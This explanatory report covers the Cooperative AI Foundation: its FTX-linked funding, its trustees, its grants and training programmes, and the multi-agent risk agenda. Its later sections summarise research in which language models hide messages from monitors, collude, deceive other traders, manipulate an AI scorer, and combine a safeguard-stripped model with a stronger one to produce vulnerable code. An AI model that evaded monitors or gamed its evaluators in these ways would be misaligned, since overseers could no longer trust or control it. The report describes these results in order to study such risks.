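At least part of CERR's wealth came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a WSJ Pro Bankruptcy report, describes how CERR got this money. Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019.

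FTX was about to issue a digital token called FTT, and offered it to early employees for 5 cents each a few weeks before public trading began at $1. Donnelly asked to receive $562,000 of his salary in FTT, which came to about 11.2 million tokens. At his request, FTX sent them as a grant to the Swiss charity he had co-founded. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens after public trading began, while Donnelly was still working at FTX.

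At the opening price, the whole gift was worth about $11.2 million, twenty times the salary Donnelly gave up but less than CERR later committed to the Cooperative AI Foundation alone. CERR's total assets grew far larger. The EA Forum put them at around $200 million in July 2022. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* (2023), a trade-press account of the same newspaper report, puts them at about $150 million after the bankruptcy, with about $30 million of that stuck in an account on the exchange.

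CryptoSlate attributes the whole $150 million to selling the tokens at $1, which cannot be right because that would have taken 150 million tokens. Most of the wealth must have come from sales at higher prices, from investments or from other donors, and it is unclear how much came from each. The funder's early capital did include a large gift of FTX's tokens, but saying that FTX paid for Cooperative AI would therefore be too simple.

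Whose money it was could matter legally because, CryptoSlate reports, FTX's representatives said after the bankruptcy that they would try to recover donations to charities. Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, maintained that the tokens were his client's unpaid wages and had not belonged to the exchange. In *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his law firm, Mintz, Halperin added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. The charity's financial statements confirm that the tokens were transferred, but the claim that they were salary comes from Halperin. The academics who joined the foundation's board in 2021 did so more than a year before FTX collapsed.

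Donnelly chaired the board of a group that openly aimed to reduce s-risks, which is further evidence that a new label did not win over the funder. More plausibly, the name and the academics attached to it gave CERR a good way to fund work on a problem that its co-founder and advisers already considered important.

The funder now operates on a larger scale, giving around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum. Macroscopic Ventures says on a jobs board that it deploys up to $100 million a year, a figure that includes investments as well as grants. Besides AI, it supports work on animal welfare and on the dangers of fanatical ideologies.

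### What the foundation received and spent

The foundation's accounts cover the second half of 2022 and all of 2023 and 2024. *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, from the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales, gives the same totals for income and spending as the accounts.

| Period | Income | Spending | Grants included in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £12,750 |
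| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 |

Over six months in late 2022, the foundation had three employees, made almost no grants, and had not yet received most of the income it recorded. In 2023 it hired more staff, and grants made up 77% of its spending. That share fell to 59% in 2024, partly because staff costs more than doubled to £381,545. The foundation generally counts a grant in the year it makes the offer, so the recipient may get some of the money later.

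Almost all the foundation's income came from one funder, Polaris Ventures, which was later renamed Macroscopic Ventures. In 2023 it gave £1,948,409, or 99% of the foundation's income that year, as an instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* gives the commitment as $11.4 million and records a $3.0 million instalment, again nearly all of the year's income. The $11.4 million is probably part of the original $15 million, because the foundation's website still gave $15 million as the total in 2026.

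The charity could not have continued for long without this funder, though at the end of 2024 it held reserves of £2.7 million, enough for about a year and a half at that year's rate of spending. Other organisations joined the charity in a large funding call in 2026.

### The present trustees

The five founding trustees were still on the board at the end of 2023, but its membership changed a good deal in 2025. Amodei resigned in March. In May, Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined. Donnelly resigned on 6 June, and Clifton became a trustee the same day. Thore Graepel, who co-wrote both *Open Problems* and the *Nature* commentary, joined in October.

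By May 2026, the official data listed Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton as trustees. Horvitz had probably left, since he appears in an earlier copy of the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* but was no longer listed. The foundation's website still showed him.

Clifton, who wrote the suffering-focused group's agenda, joined the board of the foundation the group had helped set up. He is also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. He joined on the day the funder's co-founder left, so in practice the seat looks like the funder's, whatever its formal status.

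Hammond, the former fellow, has had more influence over daily work. He was acting executive director, became research director in 2023, and then led the foundation jointly with a managing director. In September 2026, Fernández Ashman reported in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that the foundation had appointed its first chief executive and that Hammond was still research director.

### How much does the overlap matter?

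The most serious concern is independence. A foundation with one main donor has reason to approve projects the donor will like, even if the donor never asks it to. Clifton can also vote on larger grants. In 2023 the trustees had the final decision on grants above £200,000, and by the following year's report they had lowered this limit to £50,000. Most of the foundation's grants to universities are larger than that.

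The foundation has some safeguards. A committee that includes outside advisers reviews applications before the trustees see them. The trustees are unpaid and claimed no expenses in 2023 or 2024. Clifton has one vote in five. None of the grants listed for those two years went to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The people behind the foundation also didn't need a new charity to send the group more money, because CERR was already paying the group directly.

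Outsiders, such as researchers considering a grant application, would also have had to read documents from several organisations to see how they were connected. The foundation disclosed its donor and the amount from the start, and its website now lists Clifton's post at the funder. The Center on Long-Term Risk published its advisory role, its part in the transition team, Donnelly's position on its board and its dependence on CERR. CERR did not mention in its public statement of support that one of the prospective trustees had co-founded it.

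The foundation did not point out the connection in its accounts either. For both 2023 and 2024 it reported no related-party transactions, which are dealings between a charity and people or organisations closely tied to those who run it. Donnelly was a trustee in both years and had co-founded the funder, but that is not enough to tell whether the funder's grants should have been included. It depends on how much control or influence he had over the funder at the time. The auditors approved both sets of accounts, but the foundation could easily have added a sentence about Donnelly's connection to the donor.

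## What has the foundation's money paid for, and did academics join?

Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant money has gone to computer scientists at well-known universities, many of whom already studied how agents interact. The foundation has also paid for PhD fellowships, summer schools and competitions, which probably brought in more newcomers than the research grants did.

### The research grants

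In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation published details of ten grants made since 2021, and in July 2025 it added five more (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024, 2025). The fifteen grants total about $3 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Years | Main field | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (Conitzer) | $500,000 | 2021–25 | Game theory | Game and decision theory for advanced agents |
| Oxford (Foerster, Schroeder de Witt) | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Machine learning | Agents that allow for how others learn |
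| MIT (Hadfield-Menell) | $134,175 | 2023–24 | Machine learning | The Melting Pot contest |
| University College London (Khan) | £10,000 | 2023 | Machine learning | Guiding how an opponent learns |
| Cornell (Halpern) | $123,682 | 2023–25 | Computer science | Defining and signalling intentions |
| Bonn (Barfuss) | €172,000 | 2023–25 | Complex systems | When groups of learners start to cooperate unprompted |
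| Washington and Berkeley (Jaques, Levine) | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Machine learning | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| Harvard (Gerstgrasser, Parkes) | $140,000 | 2024 | Computer science and economics | Leaders whose commitments make others cooperate |
| Harvard (Procaccia) | $233,264 | 2024–25 | Social choice | AI systems that serve a whole group |
| Stanford (Gerstenberg, Sadigh) | $500,000 | 2024–25 | Psychology and computer science | How people judge helping and hindering |
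| New York University (Vinitsky) | $150,974 | 2024–25 | Machine learning | Adapting quickly to new teammates |
| Harvard (Doshi-Velez) | $213,707 | 2024–27 | Machine learning | Support for humanitarian negotiators |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (Taylor) | £74,344 | 2025–26 | Machine learning | How training produces goals such as spite |
| Uppsala (Hatz) | SEK 639,830 | 2025–26 | Peace research | Measuring the ability to coerce |
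| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | International security | Dangers to peace from interacting agents |

The two lists leave out some grants. In its accounts for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation recorded £276,001 for the University of Michigan and £233,416 for the University of Washington, and neither sum matches a project in the table. By July 2025 it had made four more grants that it had not yet described.

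Most of the sums in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2023 accounts match the published amounts when converted at about $1.27 to the pound. Stanford's £392,695, for example, is $500,000. Cornell's £194,277 is about $247,000, twice the published figure, so Halpern's project may have received a second grant of the same size. Carnegie Mellon's £308,855 is about $393,000, which would fit within the laboratory's original $500,000, so it was probably not a new grant.

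The grants went mainly to computer science. Only the two Swedish grants, worth about $100,000 together, went to specialists in peace and security. One of the two largest grants went partly to psychology, for a Stanford project in which people see simulated agents and say who helped whom.

Some of the projects address problems that earlier work left open. Ariel Procaccia's project studies how one AI system should act for several people who want different things. The system infers their preferences from their behaviour, then combines them either by a vote or by maximizing the product of their utilities, as the Nash rule does. Neither method requires comparing how strongly two people feel. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala, is looking for practical ways to measure how good an AI system is at coercion. Dafoe and colleagues called for such tests in 2020.

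The grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk is also new in that the foundation had listed no payments to the group in 2023 or 2024. The grant is small and its topic fits the foundation's mission, but the group helped set up the foundation. At £74,344, the grant is also above the £50,000 threshold at which the trustees take the final decision. It is unclear whether they approved it before or after Clifton joined them in June 2025.

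Academics were willing to apply. The Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 applications in 2024. It funded three, worth £657,000, and asked two other applicants to revise their proposals. In its report for 2023, which Dafoe signed in June 2024, the foundation expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if enough good proposals arrived. But it spent only £1.03 million that year on grants of every kind, including fellowships. It also ended the year with large reserves, so it seems to have been short of suitable projects rather than money.

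The foundation responded by defining its scope more precisely, asking only the best applicants for a full proposal, and opening a track for early-career researchers. This suggests that many of the 350 applicants had not understood what the foundation wanted, or had tried to fit their existing plans to it.

### Fellowships, schools and seminars

The foundation's training programmes have reached far more people than its research grants. These are the numbers it has published, except that the figure for applications in Cape Town is an estimate from the acceptance rate:

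| Programme | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Summer school 2023 | – | About 50 |
| Summer school 2024, Santa Cruz | – | 46 |
| Summer school 2025, Marlow | – | Over 65 |
| Summer school 2026, Toronto | – | 45 |
| PhD fellowship 2025 | 177 | 16 |
| PhD fellowship 2026 | 240 | 14 |
| Research fellowship 2026, Cape Town | About 1,000 | 10 |

The summer schools are short courses, mostly for students. The Cooperative AI Foundation invited applicants from economics and sociology as well as computer science to the 2025 school (*Cooperative AI Events*). Attendance that year was the highest so far (*Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, 2025), and it was lower at the 2026 school in Toronto (*‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026). The number of places may have limited attendance, so the drop doesn't show that interest fell.

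Tilli (2025) reports in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that 74% of those at the 2024 school felt more motivated to pursue a career in Cooperative AI. But people who give up several days for a course are already interested, and answering a survey takes much less commitment than pursuing a career. Tilli acknowledges that it is too early to judge long-term results.

The Cooperative AI Foundation received 177 applications for its first PhD fellowships, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025), although the charity's accounts give 150. The higher figure is probably right, because *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) describes the next year's 240 applications as a 35% increase. Assessors found 30% of the first-round applications relevant and of high quality. Eight of that round's 16 successful candidates received full funding, and the other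 eight received a smaller package. In 2026 the best-placed applicants could get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. The foundation is now taking applications for 2027.

The three-month programme in Cape Town was the most selective. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, AI Safety South Africa ran it and two other funds shared the cost. The ten fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India and Brazil. Their mentors included Conitzer, Hammond and Joel Leibo of DeepMind.

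The foundation also pays for places on programmes that others run. Its article *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* gives examples, including $34,147 for two scholars at MATS, a mentoring scheme for AI safety researchers. The foundation also supports a track at PIBBSS, a fellowship that compares intelligence in natural and artificial systems. One PIBBSS fellow, Aron Vallinder, studied whether populations of language-model agents develop stable norms of cooperation over time. Edward Hughes, a co-author of *Open Problems*, mentored him.

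### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Before most of this money was spent, the suffering-focused group and Dafoe had worked together on *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021). The paper addressed a weakness in the games that researchers usually chose. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, but in bargaining problems the players must also settle which agreement to choose.

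In the earlier table of agreements, X gives A 12 and B 1, while Z gives each 5. If A follows the utilitarian rule and B the egalitarian one, A insists on X, B insists on Z, and both get nothing.

The problem gets worse when agents punish defection, as in the method Clifton had outlined for reinforcement learners. When B tries to follow its own standard, A treats this as defection and punishes B, and B has the same reason to punish A. One of the methods Stastny and colleagues tested was close to Clifton's, so the paper partly tested the group's own proposal.

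The experiments used simple repeated games and a game in which agents move around a grid collecting coins. The researchers trained agents separately, then paired them. Agents could usually cooperate with partners they had not trained with in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, but cooperation often broke down in the bargaining problems when the two agents had learned different standards.

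The proposed remedy was to let each agent accept several standards. If A accepts either standard and B accepts only the egalitarian one, A switches to it and they settle on Z. Agents with this flexibility cooperated significantly more often.

However, a stubborn opponent can exploit a flexible agent. In the example, A would get 12 from X but accepts 5 because B will not move. A designer who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents again get 0. According to the paper, an agent can't be both fully safe from exploitation and able to cooperate with everyone.

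The paper is good evidence that the two research programmes could work on the same technical question. It was presented at a NeurIPS workshop on Cooperative AI, and readers could follow its argument without caring about s-risks. But its subject, bargaining failure, had been central to the group's agenda since 2019.

### Cooperation between similar programs

One result from the Carnegie Mellon laboratory addresses the fragility of program equilibrium, in which a stray blank line can make two otherwise cooperative programs defect. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Roger Grosse, Vincent Conitzer and Jakob Foerster gave each agent a single number measuring its similarity to the other, instead of the other's full source code. An agent can then cooperate when the match is close and defect otherwise.

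The arms race from earlier shows why this can work. If two copies of such a program recognize each other, both disarm and get −1. Suppose one player switches to a program that always arms, and the measure exposes the difference with probability p. The switcher gets −2 when exposed and 0 otherwise, which averages −2p. That is no better than −1 if p is at least 50%, so the player gains nothing by switching.

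Some errors are tolerable too. If each copy mistakes the other for a stranger 10% of the time, their average payoff falls to −1.1, and the measure has to detect at least 55% of those who switch. A cleverer player might change its program only slightly, so that it arms a little more often but still looks similar, so the measure has to respond to small changes that matter.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure, the single number supports the same cooperative outcomes as complete access to the code. They also tried the idea with neural networks, which they first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents. When the networks then learned selfishly, they could still end up cooperating, at least partly.

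This improves on exact matching because companies are more likely to reveal a rough measure of similarity than their code. But someone has to calculate that measure honestly, and rival companies may build systems that aren't similar. Mutual defection also remains stable, so the method makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

Akash Kundu, one of the Cape Town fellows, also worked on similarity-based cooperation. Emanuel Tewolde, one of Conitzer's PhD students at Carnegie Mellon, has moved towards comparing cooperation mechanisms in practice. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published his introduction to CoopEval, a framework for testing which mechanisms help AI agents cooperate.

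### The Concordia contest

The foundation has supported two competitions at NeurIPS. The Melting Pot contest of 2023 was for reinforcement-learning agents, and 117 teams made 672 submissions for a share of $10,000. It extended an existing set of tests with new situations that called for coordination, bargaining and enforcement. The Concordia contest, a year later, was a similar competition for agents based on language models.

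In Concordia, a language model runs an imaginary world like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe what they want to do in words, and the game master decides what happens. Each entrant designed an agent, which the organisers tested with new partners and in new situations. The scenarios ranged from negotiations to collective action, where everyone gains if enough people join in but each would prefer to leave the effort to others.

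The contest drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, and the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 did better than the strongest agent the organisers had supplied. Chandler Smith and colleagues (2025) later found large gaps between what the agents could do and what reliable cooperation would need, particularly when the agents had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

The best feature of the design is its use of unfamiliar partners, since an agent that cooperates only with its training partners is not much use. Scores are harder to interpret, because an agent that does well in a negotiation may have found a better deal for both sides or just driven a harder bargain. Rankings can also give entrants a reason to hold their rivals back. The foundation was evidently thinking about this problem in July 2026, when it published "Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives" on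 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog*.

The 197 entrants show that the contest attracted attention, but they are weaker evidence that people joined the field. An entry may take a few days, and NeurIPS contests attract people who enjoy contests.

### Were the academics new to the subject?

About half of the 15 published grants went to people with established work on multi-agent learning, game theory or group decisions. Conitzer, Halpern, Parkes and Procaccia had all worked on such questions for more than a decade before anyone used the name "Cooperative AI". For them, joining the field meant accepting a new label and some money for research close to what they already did.

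The money still increased the amount of research, without Conitzer or Foerster having to change fields. Conitzer's grant helped to start a laboratory, and Foerster's paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in his new group at Oxford.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's advisers, grantees and speakers also overlap. Three of its seven advisers co-wrote *Open Problems*, and another three hold or have held its grants. Seven of the eight speakers at its 2022 seminars already had a grant or a formal role at the foundation, or got one later. Some of this overlap is natural in a new field with few experts to invite.

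The group of researchers involved has grown since then. Of the 14 seminars the Cooperative AI Foundation listed between June 2025 and September 2026, nine had a main speaker with no published grant from the foundation and no post there. These speakers included researchers from Chicago, Amsterdam, Singapore and Tübingen. Several have mentored the foundation's trainees, but none of them founded the field.

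Comparing what individual researchers published before and after they adopted the name "cooperative AI" would be a better way to judge how much of this is new than counting papers that use the phrase. The count would rise even if established researchers only changed their vocabulary, and it would miss papers that still use terms like "social dilemmas" or "mixed-motive games".

Most of the likely newcomers are students, but nine of the 30 PhD fellows had a supervisor who had received a foundation grant, and one already worked for the foundation. These students might have worked on similar problems anyway. At least six of the 30 have also been through MATS, so some of the field's new researchers come from AI safety.

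Other disciplines have contributed less than Dafoe and colleagues hoped in 2020. Three of the 14 fellows chosen in 2026 worked in statistics, cognitive science or information studies, and nearly everyone else in the two cohorts was in computer science. The grants to Uppsala and Stockholm suggest that the foundation has begun to reach political scientists, but they came four years after the foundation was announced.

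Few of the foundation's grantees and fellows come from the suffering-focused community. One of the 15 published grants went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and one of the 30 fellows, Nathaniel Sauerberg, lists a past position there. Another fellow had worked with Clifton. The fellows write their own biographies and may leave such links out, so the number could be higher. The community has been much better represented among the people who run the foundation, where Hammond directs research and Clifton is a trustee.

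## How did the agenda broaden to risks among many AI agents?

Earlier agendas for Cooperative AI mostly listed topics to study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal with some independence, for example by trading shares or booking travel for its owner. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the paper in February 2025 as its first technical report. Sixteen months later, the report helped inspire a funding call of up to $10 million.

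The case for a separate list is that making each agent safe is not enough. If the two states in the arms race described earlier let machines decide for them, each machine could do exactly what its state wanted, and both states would still end up with −2 instead of −1. Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single system, including the alignment problem. They also left out nearly all the benefits of having many agents and acknowledged that most of the risks had not yet appeared.

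### The 44 authors

The foundation's researchers organised the report after talks in 2023 with members of the British government body now called the AI Security Institute. Seven of the report's 44 authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and one, Clifton, listed the Center on Long-Term Risk. Alan Chan listed the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe founded. By affiliation, eight authors belong to the line of research that began with DeepMind and Dafoe, one belongs to the suffering-focused line, and 35 belong to neither.

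This count understates the suffering-focused group's role. Five of the seven DeepMind authors were advisers, who contributed least, while Clifton was one of six organisers. Hammond, the lead author, was a former fellow of the group, and its fund had supported Oesterheld. The paper also had ties to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Hughes, Leibo and Kate Larson had co-written. Dafoe is thanked in the acknowledgements but was not an author.

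People from both lines of work collaborated on the same chapters. Clifton, Hughes and Leibo led the chapter on conflict, and Oesterheld and Kovařík, who had both worked on surrogate goals, led the one on commitment and trust.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same outcome but fail to achieve it. For example, drivers can safely use either side of the road, but only if they all use the same one. For the report, researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. In 40 simulated encounters on a two-lane road, the pair blocked the ambulance 31 times (77.5%). Two copies without this training blocked it twice (5%).

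The result is unsurprising because the two models had learned opposite habits in training and had no chance to agree on a rule first. Each model was following correct rules, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating.

They are less optimistic about conflict, because a more capable agent may be better at serving its owner at other people's expense. They define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This covers wars and lawsuits, but also much smaller problems. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, which is convenient for its owner and bad for everyone else. The definition is much broader than the subject of Clifton's 2020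 agenda, which was catastrophic conflict.

The evidence on conflict comes from simulations. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and others, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Of the 15 language models tested, even the best kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent began to take too much, the others often took more too. In another study, language models controlled eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation even when peaceful options were available. (Neither result says much about how often agents would meet such situations in real use.)

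Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and economists found that the algorithms raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests collusion, though higher margins alone don't show how the algorithms set their prices.

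Language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. In one experiment, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. This matters for AI safety because many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to watch another, and those plans fail if the two collude. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues had discussed price-fixing as a possible side effect of better cooperation, but by 2025 collusion was one of the three main failures.

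### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues then describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely. They don't claim the list is complete, and some of the conditions overlap.

The first is **information asymmetry**, in which one agent knows something that another does not. Suppose an agent is selling data that cost it nothing to supply. The buyer's agent is equally likely to value the data at 40 or 100, and the seller doesn't know which. Asking for 40 always earns 40, while asking for 100 earns 50 on average, so the seller asks for 100. Half the time there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one at 30. More capable agents would have the same problem, because neither agent made a mistake.

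Agents with private information can also gain by deceiving others. In one simulated market, an agent trained to maximize its profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and mislead the other traders. As a possible remedy, Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that agents can reach better agreements if they can reveal private facts on the condition that doing so won't leave them worse off.

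**Network effects** can make small faults grow as work passes from agent to agent. In an experiment for the report, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and answered the questions from the new text. It got about 96% right at first and less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might seem acceptable to an editor who checked only one. The style instructions may explain some of the loss, since a humorous version or one for teenagers can leave facts out on purpose.

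Deliberate attacks can spread in the same way. Gu and others showed that a single doctored image could pass harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. Because many agents run on the same few models, one flaw can also make many of them fail together.

**Selection pressures** are the forces in training and in the market that favour some traits over others. Suppose developers keep whichever agent scores higher than its rival. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 gains a 2-point advantage, although both are worse off. Such selection can produce spite, which the foundation later gave the Center on Long-Term Risk a grant to study.

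In Vallinder and Hughes's study of cooperation among language-model agents, later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and then cooperated less, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. The models had similar capabilities at the start, so the differences seem to come from their dispositions. The ranking is out of date because all three companies have since released newer models.

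Agents that react to each other can also create **destabilising dynamics**, such as runaway feedback loops. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. In the more serious flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume reached almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Such programs act too fast for people to step in when something goes wrong.

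**Commitment and trust** is the risk factor closest to Clifton's agenda. Like him, Hammond and colleagues discuss commitment races and warn that the ability to commit can help agents make threats as well as agreements. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's files after payment.

Automated commitments are hard to take back. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. This made retaliation credible but left little chance of stopping a mistake. In Iraq in 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust it, so letting humans override a system does not always prevent mistakes.

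The authors suggest limiting the commitments agents can make and building trust through reputation instead. Someone could still gain a reputation for carrying out threats, but they would have to bear any losses from doing so and avoid later punishment.

**Emergent agency** means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. One termite can't build a mound, but a colony can. Similarly, an AI tool that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that makes chemicals might together design a dangerous compound. This is the most speculative of the seven, and the only one for which the report has no case study of its own.

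The last is **multi-agent security**. A strong model may refuse to help with an attack, while a weaker one is willing but not skilled enough. Jones and others split such tasks between Claude 3 Opus and a Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Each model alone produced the requested vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together the two produced it 43% of the time, so testing them separately would have made them seem safer than they were.

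Another experiment looked at attacks on an AI overseer. Researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that explained how certain instructions can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score from 0 to 10. Nobody asked it to cheat, but when it was told that another model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases and got scores of 1,000. It never tried this when told that the scorer was human.

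### Agents with different owners

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still fairly rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. By June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* said that people were increasingly using agents in groups. In most cases one person or organisation still ran the whole group, but agents with different owners were starting to meet on shared digital infrastructure.

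The problem is harder when the agents have different owners. A company that runs all the agents can give them the same goal, read their messages and switch them off. When the agents belong to fifty companies, nobody can do all of this, and the companies' interests partly conflict. Cooperative AI researchers had been modelling this situation for years with two or three simple learners.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon communicate, negotiate and trade with one another. It notes that most safety tests still examine one model at a time, and that researchers lack tools to predict or measure sudden changes in how large groups of agents behave. Such changes might cause an unexpected burst of economic activity or create new security problems.

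Neither the foundation nor DeepMind gave a figure for how many agents with different owners already interact, so this part of their case is largely a forecast. The experiments above are better evidence that groups of agents need their own tests than that dangerous groups are common. They also used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models might coordinate better but might also collude better. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a post on lessons from recent real incidents among agents.

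Other funders had also become interested. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, offers funding for multi-agent security in its *Request for Proposals*. It prefers practical systems that can be tested in real settings over pure theory, and asks for designs that protect vulnerable participants.

### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026 the foundation opened a call for research proposals with four partners: Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state funder; Google DeepMind; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

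The stated reason was that companies would solve some of the problems themselves, but others would "fall through the gaps". A developer has good reason to make its own agents reliable, because customers will pay for that, but less reason to fund a way of reporting incidents that also helps all its competitors. Applicants therefore had to explain why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem they proposed to work on. Schmidt Sciences' webpage *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* gives the same rationale, almost word for word.

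The partners asked for work in four areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can repeat and compare experiments.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents gain new abilities, why networks fail or become volatile, and how to detect dangerous behaviour that appears only in the group.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress tests of the protocols that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
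- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large numbers of agents already in use and limit the harm they do together.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or a narrow technical project, or between $300,000 and $1 million for something more ambitious. Projects could last one or two years. For-profit companies could take part but not lead. If the partners spent the full $10 million, they could fund ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. The $10 million is about three times the total of the foundation's fifteen published grants.

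The foundation could hardly have paid for this from its own reserves. One or more of the partners will pay for each project, but they didn't publish how much each partner would contribute. Google has a commercial interest in the result, because people are more likely to use its agents if they trust them to deal safely with other companies' agents. That interest doesn't make the research less useful, but independent researchers may need to be willing to publish findings that are awkward for one of their funders.

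Applications closed in early August, and the partners planned to announce their decisions in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation had listed no awards on its blog by early October 2026.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, three papers inspired the call. The first was the 2025 report. The second, Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety", considered the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from a network of specialised systems instead of a single one. The third, ARIA's "Scaling Trust", argued for infrastructure that lets agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. The foundation also listed Clifton's agenda among the earlier work on which these papers built. Dafoe and colleagues had not cited it in 2020, but by 2026 the two lines of research were drawing on some of the same work.

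### How the stated harm changed

The description of what researchers are trying to prevent changed between 2020 and 2026:

| | *Open Problems*, 2020 | *Multi-Agent Risks*, 2025 | Funding call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main harm** | Missed joint gains and avoidable losses | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion | Dangerous or unpredictable behaviour by large groups of agents |
| **Who interacts** | People, machines and organisations | Mainly advanced AI agents | Many agents with different owners |
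| **Threats** | A downside of better cooperative abilities | Discussed under both conflict and commitment | Not named, though commitment protocols are in scope |
| **Long-run stakes** | Bad ways of interacting could become locked in | Brief mentions of existential catastrophe and loss of control | Very capable AI could emerge from a network |
| **Extreme suffering** | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |

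The harm in the 2020 paper was often a missed benefit, such as two parties failing to reach an agreement, whereas in the later documents it is more often damage done by the agents themselves. This shift brings the field closer to mainstream AI safety and gives companies and governments a more obvious reason to fund it. The Cooperative AI Foundation still pursues the more positive aim, and in the summer of 2026 it published posts on AI for democracy and on letting AI representatives deliberate for people.

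Threats received more attention in 2025 than in 2020. Hammond and colleagues discuss AI systems that blackmail people with private information or hack other systems to limit their resources. They also cite work on safe Pareto improvements, spite and cooperation between similar agents. Much of the suffering-focused group's technical agenda therefore remained. A year later, the call named none of these subjects, although a study of extortion could fit under agent infrastructure if it dealt with commitments.

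Hammond and colleagues give less prominence to the long-run stakes. They mention earlier work on existential catastrophe but wanted "more concrete examples at a more modest scale". They also mention what they call a speculative possibility, that a group of agents could improve itself by automating AI research.

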